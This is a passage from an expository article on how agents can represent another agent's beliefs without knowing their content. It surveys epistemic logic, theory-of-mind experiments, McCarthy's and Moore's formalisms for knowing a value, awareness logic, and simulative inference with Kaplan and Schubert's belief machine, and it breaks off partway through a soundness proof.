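# Modelling another agent's beliefs without knowing what they are

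## What it means to model a belief you do not know

Agents that deal with one another need to represent what the others believe. A negotiator wants to know what the other side thinks a house is worth, and a driver relies on other drivers knowing what a red light means. The modeller (the agent that represents another's beliefs) can sometimes state what the target (the agent whose beliefs it represents) believes, but often it cannot. Suppose Bob tosses a coin, covers it with his hand and looks underneath. Ann sees him look but does not see the coin. She now knows that Bob knows whether it landed heads or tails, so she can ask him or refuse to bet against him. But she could not complete the sentence "Bob believes that the coin landed ...". Logicians, psychologists, economists and computer scientists have given different answers to the question of what an agent in Ann's position must be able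 to represent to reason in this way.

### The coin and its two worlds

The standard formal treatment comes from epistemic logic, the branch of philosophical logic that studies knowledge and belief. Jaakko Hintikka laid its foundations in 1962. *Beyond knowing that* (Wang, 2016) describes Hintikka's view of knowledge as the elimination of uncertainty. An uncertain agent considers several ways things might be, called possible worlds, and learning something means ruling some of them out.

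The coin example needs only two worlds: H, the actual one, where it landed heads, and T, where it landed tails. Before Bob looks, neither he nor Ann can tell H from T. Looking removes his uncertainty but not hers. *The logic of ontic and epistemic change* (van Ditmarsch and Kooi, 2014) derives this outcome from a general rule, using a nearly identical case in which Anne looks and Bill watches. It treats the look as one of two possible events: seeing heads, which can happen only in H, and seeing tails, which can happen only in T. Afterwards, an agent confuses two situations only if that agent could distinguish neither the worlds beforehand nor the events. The person who looks can distinguish the events and so learns which world is actual, while the onlooker cannot and still considers both possible.

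In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019), an agent knows a proposition at a world if and only if the proposition is true at every world the agent cannot distinguish from that one. *Commonly Knowing Whether* (2020) uses knowledge to define knowing whether. An agent knows whether a proposition holds if the agent knows that it is true or knows that it is false. The two definitions give these results for the coin.

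| Statement | At H | At T |
|---|---|---|
| Bob knows that the coin landed heads | true | false |
| Bob knows whether it landed heads | true | true |
| Ann knows that it landed heads | false | false |
| Ann knows that Bob knows that it landed heads | false | false |
| Ann knows that Bob knows whether it landed heads | true | true |

The last row matters most. Ann considers both worlds possible. At H, Bob knows that the coin landed heads, and at T, he knows that it landed tails, so Ann knows that he knows whether it landed heads. She does not know that it landed heads, because she cannot rule out T.

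Ann knows that Bob knows how the coin landed, but she does not know how it landed. Write K(Ann, φ) for "Ann knows that φ". Then K(Ann, K(Bob, heads) or K(Bob, tails)) is true, while K(Ann, K(Bob, heads)) or K(Ann, K(Bob, tails)), which moves the "or" outside what Ann knows, is false. A modeller that could store only reports such as "Bob knows that the coin landed heads" could not record what Ann knows. Knowing is factive, meaning that one can only know what is true, so if Ann knew that Bob knows the coin landed heads, she would know that it landed heads. A modeller in egocentric ignorance (one that represents the target as knowing something the modeller does not know) must therefore always represent that knowledge indirectly.

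Knowledge, as the term is normally used, requires that the actual state always be among those an individual considers possible, which rules out false beliefs. Belief has the same definition without this requirement. *Recent results on belief, knowledge and the epistemic foundations of game theory* (Battigalli and Bonanno, 1999) gives an example with two states, one in which the earth is flat and one in which it is not. Whichever state is actual, an individual considers only the flat-earth state possible, so she believes that the earth is flat even when it is not.

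Now suppose that Bob has poor eyesight and may have misread the coin. Ann needs four worlds, one for each combination of how the coin fell and how Bob thinks it fell. In all four he believes heads or believes tails, so she can still represent him as having an opinion without knowing what it is. But she loses the link between his opinion and the coin. If Bob lifts his hand and Ann sees heads, she can infer in the two-world model that he knows it is heads, but in the four-world model she still can't tell what he believes. *Knowing Whether* (2013) gives the general result behind this. When knowledge is factive, "knows that" can be defined from "knows whether" (the proposition is true, and the agent knows whether it is), but without factivity no such definition works across all models.

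### Content, list and concepts

Ann knows exactly which question Bob has settled and lacks only the content of his belief. The same can happen with questions that have more than two possible answers. For example, Ann may know that Bob knows what a password is, or who committed a murder, without knowing the answer herself.

Ann may also lack the full list of Bob's beliefs. He held the coin for a while and could have noticed its date, a nick in the rim, or that it is foreign. Ann cannot go through these one at a time, since she does not know which questions he has settled. She would like to say, more generally, that Bob knows something about the coin that she does not. The basic language of epistemic logic can express that Bob knows a particular proposition, but it has no way to express "some proposition". Wang describes a second-order epistemic logic, due to Francesco Belardinelli and Wiebe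 van der Hoek, that adds this by quantifying over propositions. It can therefore express that one agent currently knows everything another knows.

The hardest case is when Ann lacks the concepts needed to state Bob's belief. Suppose Bob collects coins and sees that this one is a doubled die, a kind of minting error that Ann has never heard of. She cannot even ask herself whether Bob believes it is a doubled die. Standard epistemic logic does not address this case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the logician begins with a fixed set of basic propositions and assumes that they exhaust the space for the agent, which leaves out both propositions the agent might acquire by learning and those of which it is unaware. Hintikka seems to have seen the issue early. In a 1969 passage reproduced in the encyclopedia's *Notes to Epistemic Logic*, he wrote that to attribute an attitude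 is to divide up the worlds "we can distinguish in the part of language we use" in making the attribution. If Ann's language cannot distinguish a coin with the error from a coin without it, no division of her worlds will match what Bob believes.

These gaps call for different remedies, because what a modeller can represent is distinct from what it can infer. A language is expressive to the extent that one can form statements about minds in it, whether or not anyone knows them to be true. Ann's language already contains "Bob knows that it landed heads" and "Bob knows that it landed tails", but she lacks the evidence to choose between them. If Bob has bet on heads and she sees him grin, she gains some evidence, but seeing him grin would not give her the concept of a doubled die. A modeller might also be able to write down every hypothesis about Bob and have no way to tell which is right. A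 logic that can state a great deal about Bob's mind and a statistical method that forecasts his bets supply different things, so they are not straightforward rivals.

### Theory of mind and the false-belief task

Psychologists call this capacity theory of mind. Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind, said that an individual has one if it imputes mental states to itself and to others. They called it a theory because nobody can observe such states directly and because one can use them to predict behaviour. Researchers have since used the term loosely. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, complains that researchers trying to build the capacity into machines have worked without a formal definition of it. Here the term means the capacity to attribute beliefs, knowledge and goals to others and to use these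 to predict their behaviour.

Premack and Woodruff's original experiment illustrates how hard it is to test whether one agent is modelling another's beliefs. They showed Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee, four short videotapes of a human actor trying to get at bananas that were out of reach. After each tape she chose between two photographs, one of which showed a solution, such as stepping onto a box. She was right on 21 of 24 trials, and all three errors came from the one problem that required lifting cement blocks off a box. Premack and Woodruff preferred the explanation that she attributed to the actor a purpose and the knowledge of how to achieve it, but they granted that the experiment could not decide the matter. Sarah might have been completing a sequence of actions familiar from her own life, or she might have put herself in the actor's place and picked what she would have done.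 A subject that attributes knowledge to the actor will choose the same photograph as one that picks what it would do itself, if subject and actor face the same problem with much the same knowledge.

The false-belief task removes this ambiguity by giving the child and a character different beliefs. The child watches the character, usually called Sally, put a marble in a basket and leave the room. While she is away, someone else moves the marble to a box. When Sally returns, the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for it, and also asks where the marble is now and where it was at the start, to check that the child has followed the story. A child who answers that Sally will look in the box has relied on its own knowledge, while one who answers "in the basket" has predicted her behaviour from a belief that the child knows to be false. According to Cuzzolin, theory-of-mind abilities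 appear in children at around three to four years of age.

The task tests the opposite of Ann's situation. The child knows more than Sally. It knows where the marble is and can state exactly what she believes, but has difficulty setting its own knowledge aside. Ann knows less than Bob, so she has nothing to set aside, but she has to represent him as having an answer without specifying what it is. Success at one does not guarantee success at the other. One can imagine a creature that keeps track of who has seen what, and so can handle Bob and the coin, but cannot attribute a false belief to anyone, or one that readily attributes false beliefs but only when it can specify their content.

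### Beliefs about beliefs

Bob may also have beliefs about Ann. A belief about a belief is a nested belief, and its depth is the number of minds in the chain below the modeller's own. Ann's knowledge that Bob knows whether the coin landed heads has depth one. Her knowledge that Bob knows she has not seen the coin has depth two, because the chain runs from Bob back to Ann. People can follow such chains only a short way, and Premack and Woodruff thought that about four steps were enough to make human beings uncomfortable.

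The two-world model does not have this problem, but it is less minimal than it looks. In both of its worlds Bob knows how the coin fell and Ann does not, so each of them knows this, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. This builds in the strong assumption that everyone saw Bob look and saw everyone else see it. Dropping the assumption requires more worlds, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* shows with a pair of cards. Ann and Bob each hold a card that is red or white and see only their own, so each knows that the other knows the colour of a card they cannot see. Ann announces that hers is red. Bob, whose card is also red, leaves it face down on the table and goes out for a moment. When he returns, he still knows the colour of both cards, but he does not know whether Ann has looked at his. The model now needs two worlds in which both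 cards are red, differing only in what Ann knows.

The chain of beliefs about beliefs has no natural stopping point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, for any fixed finite number of worlds, some statement about what agents know of one another will not fit into a model of that size. A logician can always use a larger model, but an agent with limited memory has to cut the chain somewhere, and may then meet a target that reasons beyond that point.

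### Logical omniscience

The model also idealises the reasoning of every agent, at every depth. If a proposition is true in all the worlds Bob considers possible, so is everything that follows logically from it. By the definition of knowledge, he therefore knows all the logical consequences of what he knows, as well as every logical truth. The same holds for belief. Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience. Under this definition, for example, anyone who knows the axioms of arithmetic also knows all the theorems that follow from them.

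Besides overstating what Bob knows, the possible-worlds model cannot represent some cases in which Ann does not know what he believes. Suppose Ann hears that Bob has settled a mathematical conjecture, but not which way. As in the coin example, she knows that he knows whether it is true, but she does not know herself. If the conjecture follows from axioms that Ann knows, it is true in every world she considers possible, so by the model's definition she knows it too. The model can therefore represent ignorance that comes from not having looked, but not ignorance that comes from not having worked something out.

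Hintikka acknowledged in 1962 that a person who knows a proposition does not necessarily know everything that follows from it. His first response was to reinterpret the logic as describing what is implicit in someone's knowledge and what it would be indefensible for that person to deny. Later he allowed "impossible possible worlds", which contain contradictions that the agent has failed to notice. This gives Ann her second world, but the fewer logical laws hold in such worlds, the less she can infer about Bob from what he believes. In awareness logic, a person explicitly knows only those implicitly known propositions of which the person is aware. Jago (2006) argues in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience* that both of Hintikka's replies fail. He thinks a third reply, by Max Cresswell, can be amended to work, but that it then becomes an account of knowledge in terms of sentences,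 which defenders of possible worlds often criticise. If Jago is right, a modeller that wants to represent agents who have not finished thinking must at some point represent the form in which they hold their beliefs, as well as the worlds those beliefs leave open.

### Six answers and two disputes

Researchers have proposed six main ways for Ann to model Bob without knowing what he believes. She can use a richer logic that lets her refer to whatever Bob knows without stating it. She can simulate him by reasoning from the premises she attributes to him and taking her conclusions to be his. She can assign probabilities to complete descriptions of the minds Bob might have, which game theorists call types. She can represent him as a program, using a language designed to describe minds that reason about other minds. She can track only what Bob is in a position to know, rather than what he believes,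 which some psychologists regard as the more basic capacity. Or she can train a predictor on the behaviour of many agents, so that it learns whatever internal representation helps predict a new agent's behaviour.

These answers differ on two points. The first is whether a rich enough language could express every belief another agent might hold, or whether there will always be some beliefs that the modeller's vocabulary can't express, as Ann's can't express the doubled die. The second is how much a modeller could lose by following the chain of nested beliefs only to a fixed depth when its target reasons further.

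## Referring to what another knows without stating it

Logicians give Ann a language in which she can refer to Bob's belief without stating it. For the coin, she can write out both possibilities with an "or" between them. But if Bob had looked up a telephone number, she would need a clause for every number it might be. She would do better with a phrase that stands for the answer, such as "Mary's number", and rules for reasoning with that phrase inside a report of what somebody knows. Artificial intelligence researchers worked on these rules in the late 1970s because they wanted programs that could, for example, work out whom to ask for a fact they lacked.

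### A list of sentences for each agent

In the simplest design, which needs no special language, the modeller keeps a separate list of sentences for each agent. To record that John knows a meeting is on Monday, it adds "the meeting is on Monday" to John's list. To record that John knows that Bill knows this, it adds the sentence to another list, of what John knows about Bill's knowledge. It can then find out what else John knows by running its ordinary inference procedures on John's list. Moore advocated this design in 1973, but explained in *Reasoning About Knowledge and Action* (1980) why it does not work.

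Listing what John knows becomes difficult when the modeller can't tell which of several facts he knows. Suppose the modeller learns that a meeting is on Monday or Tuesday, and that John knows which. Adding "the meeting is on Monday or Tuesday" to John's list would be too weak, because he could know that without knowing the day. The modeller could instead keep two alternative lists, one for each day, and note that one of them is right. But every further uncertainty multiplies the number of lists. In Moore's example, a second fact with three possibilities raises it from two to six. If John knew the answers to ten independent yes-or-no questions and the modeller knew none of them, it would need 1,024 lists.

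Recording what John does not know is harder still. If he does not know that the meeting is on Monday, the modeller cannot add "the meeting is not on Monday" to John's list, because that would mean he knows it isn't. Nor can it leave the sentence off, because a missing sentence means only that the modeller has no information about whether John knows it. Moore considered two repairs. One is to treat every missing sentence as something John does not know, but the modeller would then have to represent explicitly everything about John's knowledge that it was unsure of. The other is to mark each sentence as true, false or, if John does not know which, undefined. This works for facts about the meeting, but not for facts about what Bill knows. If John does not know whether Bill knows the day, there is no sentence on John's list to mark as undefined, because the design represents Bill's knowledge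 only by what is on Bill's list.

A list also cannot record that John knows Mary's telephone number if the modeller does not know the number. The modeller would need to write "Mary's number is ..." but could not fill in the digits, and "Mary's number is Mary's number" would add nothing. The modeller could name the number N and write "Mary's number is N", but this would help only if it could also record that John knows what N is, which is the same problem.

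### Knowing a number and dialling it

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, analysed the telephone number example. The obvious way to write "Pat knows Mike's telephone number" is as a relation between a person and a number: knows(pat, telephone(mike)). *Concepts as objects* (1977), an early draft of his proposal, shows the problem with this. In its example, Mary lives with Mike, so they have the same number, and telephone(mary) = telephone(mike). Ordinary logic allows one to replace any term with another that stands for the same thing, so knows(pat, telephone(mary)) follows, meaning that Pat knows Mary's number. But Pat may not know Mary's number, because he may not know that she lives with Mike.

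The same replacement is harmless for dialling, which depends only on the digits. If Pat dials Mike's number, he also dials Mary's, whether he realises it or not. McCarthy (1979), in *First Order Theories of Individual Concepts and Propositions*, traced the difference to the philosopher Gottlob Frege. In Frege's view, "Mike's telephone number" stands for the number itself in "Pat dialled Mike's telephone number", but for a concept of the number in "Pat knows Mike's telephone number".

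McCarthy's proposal was to treat concepts as objects with names of their own. In his notation, mike is the man and Mike is the concept of him. Likewise, telephone takes a person to a number, while Telephone takes the concept of a person to the concept of that person's number. A function called denot leads from a concept back to the thing it is a concept of. The facts about Pat then come out as follows:

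- Pat knows Mike's number: Know(Pat, Telephone Mike).
- Mike and Mary have the same number: denot(Telephone Mike) = denot(Telephone Mary).
- The two concepts differ: Telephone Mike ≠ Telephone Mary.

Know applies to the concept of a telephone number, so the fact that the two numbers are the same no longer justifies substituting one for the other. To conclude that Pat knows Mary's number, the modeller also needs the premise that Pat knows the two numbers are the same. Dialling applies to the number itself, so the substitution is still valid there.

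These formulas contain no digits, so a modeller can write them without knowing the number. McCarthy used Know for knowing the value of something and K for knowing that something is true. "Joe knows that Pat knows Mike's number" becomes K(Joe, Know(Pat, Telephone Mike)), which puts Joe in the position Ann was in with the coin. "Joe knows whether Pat knows Mike's number" becomes Know(Joe, Know(Pat, Telephone Mike)). Knowing whether something is true is thus a special case of knowing a value, where the value is true or false.

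A modeller can also use the notation to attribute many pieces of knowledge at once. McCarthy's example is "Lassie knows the location of all her puppies", which he formalizes by quantifying over the puppies and attributing to Lassie knowledge of where each one is. A modeller could accept this formula without knowing how many puppies there are or where any of them is. This partly covers the case where Ann lacks a full list of Bob's beliefs, provided the missing beliefs all answer the same kind of question.

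McCarthy did not say what a concept is, and he says in the abstract that the paper offers no full set of axioms. He also left open whether "Mike's number equals Mary's" and "Mary's number equals Mike's" are one concept or two. If they are one, anybody who knows the first also knows the second. The more such sentences the modeller treats as one concept, the more it can infer about Pat, but the more it also credits him with reasoning he may not have done.

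### A quantifier that reaches into the belief

Most philosophers at the time preferred to leave the telephone number as a number and treat "Pat knows that" as a modal operator, an expression that attaches to a whole sentence and inside which one cannot freely replace equals with equals. McCarthy objects in his draft that a program would need such operators for knowing, believing, wanting and necessity all in one system, which would make the system's semantics extremely complex. Moore's reply, in effect, was to reason about the possible worlds directly. His program would use ordinary logic to work out what is true in every world compatible with what Pat knows, instead of manipulating the operator.

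In a modal language, one refers to an unstated belief with a quantifier, and its position matters. Writing ∃n for "there is a number n such that", compare:

- K(Pat, ∃n telephone(Mary) = n)
- ∃n K(Pat, telephone(Mary) = n)

The first formula means that Pat knows that Mary has a number. The second means that there is a particular number that Pat knows to be hers, which is the usual meaning of "Pat knows Mary's number". Philosophers call the second construction quantifying in, because the quantifier stands outside the report of what Pat knows and binds a variable inside it.

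In Moore's possible-worlds account, the second formula is true if Mary has the same number in every world that Pat considers possible, so we don't need to specify how he thinks of the number. This answers the objection that the variable n stands for a number, however anyone might describe it, whereas what Pat knows seems to depend on how he thinks of it.

Ann's knowledge about Pat then becomes K(Ann, ∃n K(Pat, telephone(Mary) = n)). Mary's number is 5766 in one world that Ann considers possible and 5767 in another, but Pat knows the number in each. The quantifier is inside what Ann knows and outside what Pat knows, like the "or" in the formula for the coin.

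Suppose Ann knows that Pat knows both Mary's number and Mike's, but Ann knows neither number herself. Each number stays the same across all the worlds Pat considers possible, so the two numbers either match in all of them or differ in all of them. Ann can therefore infer that Pat knows whether Mike and Mary share a number, although Ann doesn't know whether they do.

Someone modelling Pat's knowledge also has to tell when knowing a description of Mary's number counts as knowing the number. Pat knows her number if he knows that it is 5766, but he may not if he knows only that it is the same as Bill's. Moore explains this by treating "5766" as a standard name, which refers to the same thing in every possible world, whereas "Bill's number" refers to different numbers in different worlds. McCarthy similarly suggested that Pat knows the value of a concept if, for some object, he knows that the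 concept's value equals the standard concept of that object. Both accounts need some privileged way of naming an answer, though Moore's uses worlds and McCarthy's uses concepts.

### Quotation

Haas (1983), in *The Syntactic Theory of Belief and Knowledge*, argued that the possible-worlds account picks out the wrong names. Suppose Pat knows that Mary's number is six times thirty-one squared. That expression stands for 5766 in every possible world, so by Moore's test Pat knows her number. Yet nobody would say he knows it until he has done the multiplication.

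Haas assumed instead that beliefs are sentences stored in an agent's memory. In his design, the modeller describes the target's sentences rather than copying them as in the list design, so it doesn't need to have them. It can record that John's memory contains a sentence of the form "Mary's number is n", where n is a numeral, without being able to produce that sentence. It can also record that John's memory contains one of two sentences, or that it lacks a certain sentence, which avoids the problems that Moore found with lists.

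Ordinary quotation marks cannot describe a sentence while leaving part of it unspecified. Consider "for some numeral n, John believes 'Mary's number is n'". Inside the quotation marks n is just a letter, so the sentence attributes to John a belief about the letter n, and the words "for some numeral n" have no effect. Haas instead quoted the symbols one at a time. He put a quotation mark in front of the symbols for "Mary", "number" and "equals" but left n unquoted, so the expression works like a form with a blank. When n is the numeral 5766, the expression denotes the sentence "Mary's number is 5766". His formula for "John knows what Mary's number is" requires that some Arabic numeral, put in the blank, gives a sentence John knows. The expression "six times thirty-one squared" does not qualify because it is not an Arabic numeral. Knowing "Mary's number is 5766" also does not automatically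 mean knowing "Mike's number is 5766", because they are different sentences.

No single kind of name is right for every purpose. In one of Haas's examples, you and John are staying at a hotel in a strange city and get lost on a walk. John asks whether you know where you are, and you say no. You phone Mary for directions, and she asks whether you know where John is, because she needs to speak to him. You say yes, he's right here, and hand him the phone. You know where John is well enough for Mary to speak to him, but not well enough to find your way. A modeller that stores only "knows where John is" will therefore make mistakes. It has to record which kind of description the target has, because the kind the target needs depends on what it is going to do with it.

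Quotation has drawbacks too. Haas assumed that all agents store their beliefs in the same internal language, which he admitted need not be true of "men, machines and Martians". A language that can name its own sentences can also lead to the paradoxes of self-reference. And a description of the sentences in John's memory does not determine which others he will infer from them, so Haas needed a separate account of John's reasoning.

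Concepts, quantifiers and quotation can all express that Pat knows the number, so the choice between them hardly matters for a program that only has to work out whom to ask. Haas's argument is stronger when the program must predict whether Pat can make a call now, because Pat needs digits to dial, and a description that picks out the same number in every possible world may not provide them.

### When the modeller lacks the concept

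All of these devices require the modeller to have a term for the question, such as "Mary's number". Ann has no such term in the case of the doubled die. *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness* (Halpern and Rêgo, 2006) develops a logic for situations like hers. In one example, a physician sends a patient to an oncologist, knowing that the oncologist is aware of things that could help and that he himself is unaware of. The physician is unlikely to know what these things are, because he would then be aware of them.

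The logic extends the awareness logic of Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern, which gives each agent, at each world, a set of sentences of which the agent is aware. Write A(i, φ) for "agent i is aware of φ", and X(i, φ) for "agent i explicitly knows φ", that is, i both knows φ and is aware of it. Halpern and Rêgo added variables that stand for sentences. An investor's knowledge that his broker is aware of something he is not then becomes

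X(investor, ∃x (A(broker, x) and not A(investor, x))).

The quantifier is again inside the scope of what the modeller knows. Ann could have learned the digits of the telephone number and then stated what Pat knew, but the investor cannot replace x with a particular fact and keep the formula true. If being aware of a sentence requires being aware of everything it mentions, he cannot know that he is unaware of a particular fact without being aware of that fact.

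Halpern and Rêgo work through the example with two facts. Let p be that the NASDAQ index is more likely to rise than fall tomorrow, and q that Amazon will announce a huge increase in earnings tomorrow. There is only one world, in which both are true, and both agents consider it possible. The investor is aware of two sentences, p and "there is something the broker is aware of and I am not". The broker is aware of p, q, "I am aware of q", "the investor is not aware of q", and the conjunction of the last two.

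| Sentence | Investor explicitly knows it | Broker explicitly knows it |
|---|---|---|
| p | yes | yes |
| q | no, because he is not aware of q | yes |
| The broker is aware of q and the investor is not | no, because he is not aware of this sentence | yes |
| There is something the broker is aware of and the investor is not | yes | no, because he is not aware of this sentence |

The general claim in the last row is true because the broker is aware of q and the investor isn't. The investor is aware of the general claim, so he explicitly knows it, although none of the sentences he is aware of mentions q.

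The broker's entry in that row is odd because he explicitly knows an instance of the general claim but not the claim itself. Halpern and Rêgo noted that one can rule this out by requiring anyone aware of an instance to be aware of the generalisation. Still, the model leaves a lot to whoever builds it. Halpern and Rêgo put the general claim into the investor's awareness set by hand, and the logic does not explain how the investor came to be aware of it or why he should believe it. In practice he would need evidence, such as the broker's training or track record.

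The variables also stand only for sentences that do not themselves contain such quantifiers. Without this restriction, deciding whether "every sentence is true" is true would require first deciding whether that same sentence is true. Because of the restriction, the investor's formula does not cover a case in which the broker's only advantage is awareness of some general claim about sentences.

Halpern and Rêgo (2009) later identified a more serious flaw in their first logic, in *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness Revisited*. It seems Ann should be able to be unsure whether there is anything about the coin for which she lacks the concept, but under the usual assumptions the logic does not allow this. If agents know what they are aware of, Ann is aware of the same sentences in every world she considers possible. The language is also the same in all of these worlds, so either she is aware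 of every sentence in all of them, or she is unaware of some sentence in all of them.

They fixed this by giving each world its own language. In one world that Ann considers possible, the vocabulary for describing the coin might contain only terms she already has, such as "heads" and the coin's date. In another, it might also contain "doubled die". She is aware of the same sentences in both worlds, but only the second has sentences about the coin that she is unaware of, so she can be unsure which world she is in. Board and Chung independently found the same problem and proposed the same remedy, though in their logic agents are unaware of objects instead of sentences.

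The added expressive power makes reasoning harder. Halpern and Rêgo proved that no procedure can always decide whether a sentence of their first logic is valid (true in every model). A program can find a proof of any valid sentence if it searches long enough, but the search may never end if the sentence is not valid. A modeller that used the full language would therefore have to leave some questions unanswered.

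### From reference to prediction

A modeller who knows that Pat knows Mary's number can most directly predict what Pat is able to do. This fact alone is not enough to predict that Pat will do anything, because he may not want to speak to her. McCarthy listed predicting the behaviour of others among the uses of his formalism, but he said that such predictions depend on what people want as well as what they believe.

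Moore made this connection precise with the example of a safe. Suppose its combination is 11L-22R-33L. Anybody with working hands can dial that sequence, and dialling it will open the safe. But it would be misleading to say that anybody can open the safe, because most people do not know which sequence to dial. In Moore's account, a person can achieve a result by an action if they are able to perform the action and know which action it is. Someone who knows how to dial combinations and knows this safe's combination knows which action will open it. So if the modeller knows that John is beside the safe and that he knows its combination, it can conclude that John can open the safe, without knowing the combination itself. It can reach the same conclusion if John does not know the combination yet but has it on a piece of paper and knows that it is written there. By the same reasoning, Pat can call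 Mary if he has a telephone and knows how to use it.

If the modeller also knows what Pat wants, it can predict what Pat will do as well as what he can do. McCarthy described a proof, about fifteen steps long, that Joe will know Mike's telephone number. Its premises are that Pat knows the number and wants Joe to know it, and it also relies on axioms about telling. Neither the premises nor the conclusion includes the number itself. The modeller can similarly predict that Pat will answer correctly if somebody asks him for the number and he is willing to tell them. McCarthy also noted that a competitor may need to show that a course of action will leave its rivals ignorant.

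Ann cannot predict which digits Pat will press, but she can predict that if Mary's number is 5766 and Pat sets out to call her, he will dial 5766, and likewise for any other number. Moore analysed tests such as litmus paper, where an observer learns from the paper's colour whether a solution is acid, provided the observer knows that the test took place and how the colour depends on the acidity. Ann can similarly learn Mary's number by watching Pat dial, if she knows that he is calling Mary.

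Several of these predictions depend on Pat knowing the number rather than just believing he does. If he is only convinced that some number is Mary's, Ann can still expect him to dial without looking it up, but she cannot expect him to reach Mary, and she learns nothing certain about Mary's number from watching him. Haas added that Pat cannot make the call if the number is stored in his memory but he cannot retrieve it at the moment.

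A modeller that lacks the concept can predict much less. The investor cannot predict how the broker will trade if Amazon's earnings rise, because that possibility has not occurred to him. To justify handing over his money, he must believe that the broker is aware of something he is not, and that it bears on the market. The first belief is not enough on its own, because he could believe the same of a plumber. With both, he can expect better returns without being able to say which trades will produce them. Similarly, if Bob offers Ann more than face value for the coin, she cannot ask whether it is a doubled die, but she can suspect that he knows something about it that she doesn't, and ask what he has noticed before she sells.

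## Running your own reasoning on another's premises

Ann needs more than a way to refer to Bob's beliefs to work out what he will infer from them. She can try simulating his reasoning. She supposes for the moment that the few beliefs she knows he has are true, reasons from them as she usually would, and takes her conclusions to be his. Kaplan and Schubert (2000), in *A computational model of belief*, give the example of somebody who sees dark clouds, hears thunder and comes to believe that it will rain. If he knows that Mary also sees and hears this, he can conclude that she expects rain, because he would expect it in her position.

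This method, simulative inference, requires no theory of how Mary reasons. But the observer knows only two of Mary's beliefs, and any of her thousands of others might lead her to a different conclusion. Kaplan and Schubert worked out conditions under which her other beliefs make no difference.

### Early simulators

Artificial intelligence researchers used simulation long before anyone stated such conditions. With the lists of sentences that Moore proposed in 1973 and later gave up, the modeller ran its own inference procedures on John's list. Barnden, in *Simulative Reasoning, Commonsense Psychology and Artificial Intelligence*, also mentions 1979 work by Creary, who emphasised that the modeller may have to withdraw conclusions it reached by simulation.

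Haas added a safeguard. As Kaplan and Schubert summarise his method, the modeller may ascribe a conclusion to John only if it knows that John has begun trying to decide whether that conclusion is true. John may have all the premises without ever having considered the question.

Konolige's deduction model (1986) represents a believer as a set of base beliefs and a set of inference rules. The believer believes everything that can be derived by applying the rules until nothing new follows. The rules can be too weak to yield every logical consequence, so the model avoids logical omniscience. However, it cannot describe a believer who changes his mind, because when he learns something that contradicts his base beliefs, the model only adds the new sentence to the old ones.

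Chalupsky and Shapiro (1996), in *Reasoning about Incomplete Agents*, describe SIMBA, a program that handles reasoning about other minds for an artificial agent called Cassie. In their example, Cassie teaches complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers, and Oscar is one of her students. She believes that he has learned the following:

- P and NP are classes of problems.
- If two classes are equivalent, every member of one is a member of the other.
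- For every problem in P, there is an algorithm that solves it in polynomial time (roughly, quickly).
- A problem called SAT is in NP.

Cassie adopts these beliefs as hypotheses, supposes that P and NP are equivalent, and derives that some algorithm solves SAT in polynomial time. She therefore takes Oscar to believe that if P and NP are equivalent, such an algorithm exists. A few weeks later, his exam paper shows that he does not believe this. Cassie was right about all his premises, so she has none to withdraw. But if she kept both the simulated conclusion and the evidence from the exam, her beliefs would be contradictory, and her logic would let her derive anything from them.

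Chalupsky and Shapiro therefore treat the result of a simulation as a default conclusion, which Cassie drops if it conflicts with beliefs that do not depend on simulation. This lets her recover from a mistake, but it does not help her tell in advance which simulations to trust.

### The belief machine

Kaplan and Schubert treat belief as the output of a computation. In their model, each agent has a belief machine, which stores what the agent learns and answers questions about it. The machine has a set of possible states, an initial state S₀, and two functions:

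- TELL(S, φ) is the state that the machine enters if it receives the sentence φ while in state S.
- ASK(S, φ) is "yes" if an agent whose machine is in state S believes φ, and "no" otherwise.

ASK must always answer in finite time, but the model leaves the rest of the design open. The machine may store sentences or diagrams, and it may reject a sentence it receives or drop old beliefs to accommodate it.

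Kaplan and Schubert use "believes" for what a person can see to be true without conscious effort, given what he has learned. Most people who can say whether 12 is prime would claim to have known the answer all along, even if they had never considered the question, whereas most who can say whether 97 is prime would say they had to work it out. The belief machine covers only effortless inferences. If someone works out that 97 is prime, he tells his machine the result, and his beliefs change.

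Write B(Bob, φ) for "Bob believes φ", and TELL(S, φ₁, ..., φₙ) for the state that results from telling the machine these sentences one after another. The simulative rule is:

From B(Bob, φ₁), ..., B(Bob, φₙ), conclude B(Bob, ψ), if ASK(TELL(S₀, φ₁, ..., φₙ), ψ) = yes.

Ann starts a fresh machine, gives it the beliefs she attributes to Bob, and asks it about ψ. If the answer is yes, she concludes that Bob believes ψ.

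Whether she can rely on this depends on the machine. Write Bel(S) for the set of sentences that a machine in state S believes. Call a sequence of sentences loss-free (Kaplan and Schubert's term is "monotonically acceptable") if the machine accepts each sentence as it arrives and loses no earlier belief. In symbols, Bel(S) ∪ {φ} ⊆ Bel(TELL(S, φ)) at each step. Kaplan and Schubert place three constraints on the machine:

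- Closure: if ASK(S, φ) = yes, then Bel(TELL(S, φ)) = Bel(S). Telling the machine something it already believes does not change what it believes.
- Finite basis: for every state S, there is a finite sequence φ₁, ..., φₙ, loss-free from S₀, such that Bel(TELL(S₀, φ₁, ..., φₙ)) = Bel(S). Whatever a machine now believes, one could bring a fresh machine to believe exactly the same things without it losing a belief on the way.
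- Commutativity: if φ₁, ..., φₙ is loss-free from S, then so is every reordering of it, and Bel(TELL(S, φ₁, ..., φₙ)) is the same for all of them.

### Why a partial list is enough

Kaplan and Schubert proved that the simulative rule is sound for any machine that meets these constraints, meaning it never leads from true premises to a false conclusion. Suppose Bob's machine is in state S and he believes φ₁, ..., φₙ. Ann tells these sentences to a fresh machine, and it answers yes to ψ. The proof that Bob believes ψ has four steps.

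1. By finite basis, some loss-free sequence χ₁, ..., χₘ gives a fresh machine exactly Bob's beliefs, so Bel(TELL(S₀, χ₁, ..., χₘ)) = Bel(S). Ann does not need to know what these sentences are.
2. Bob believes φ₁, ..., φₙ, so a machine that has received χ₁, ..., χₘ believes them too. By closure, telling it φ₁, ..., φₙ as well changes none of its beliefs. The longer sequence χ₁, ..., χₘ, φ₁, ..., φₙ is therefore also loss-free and also leads to Bel(S).
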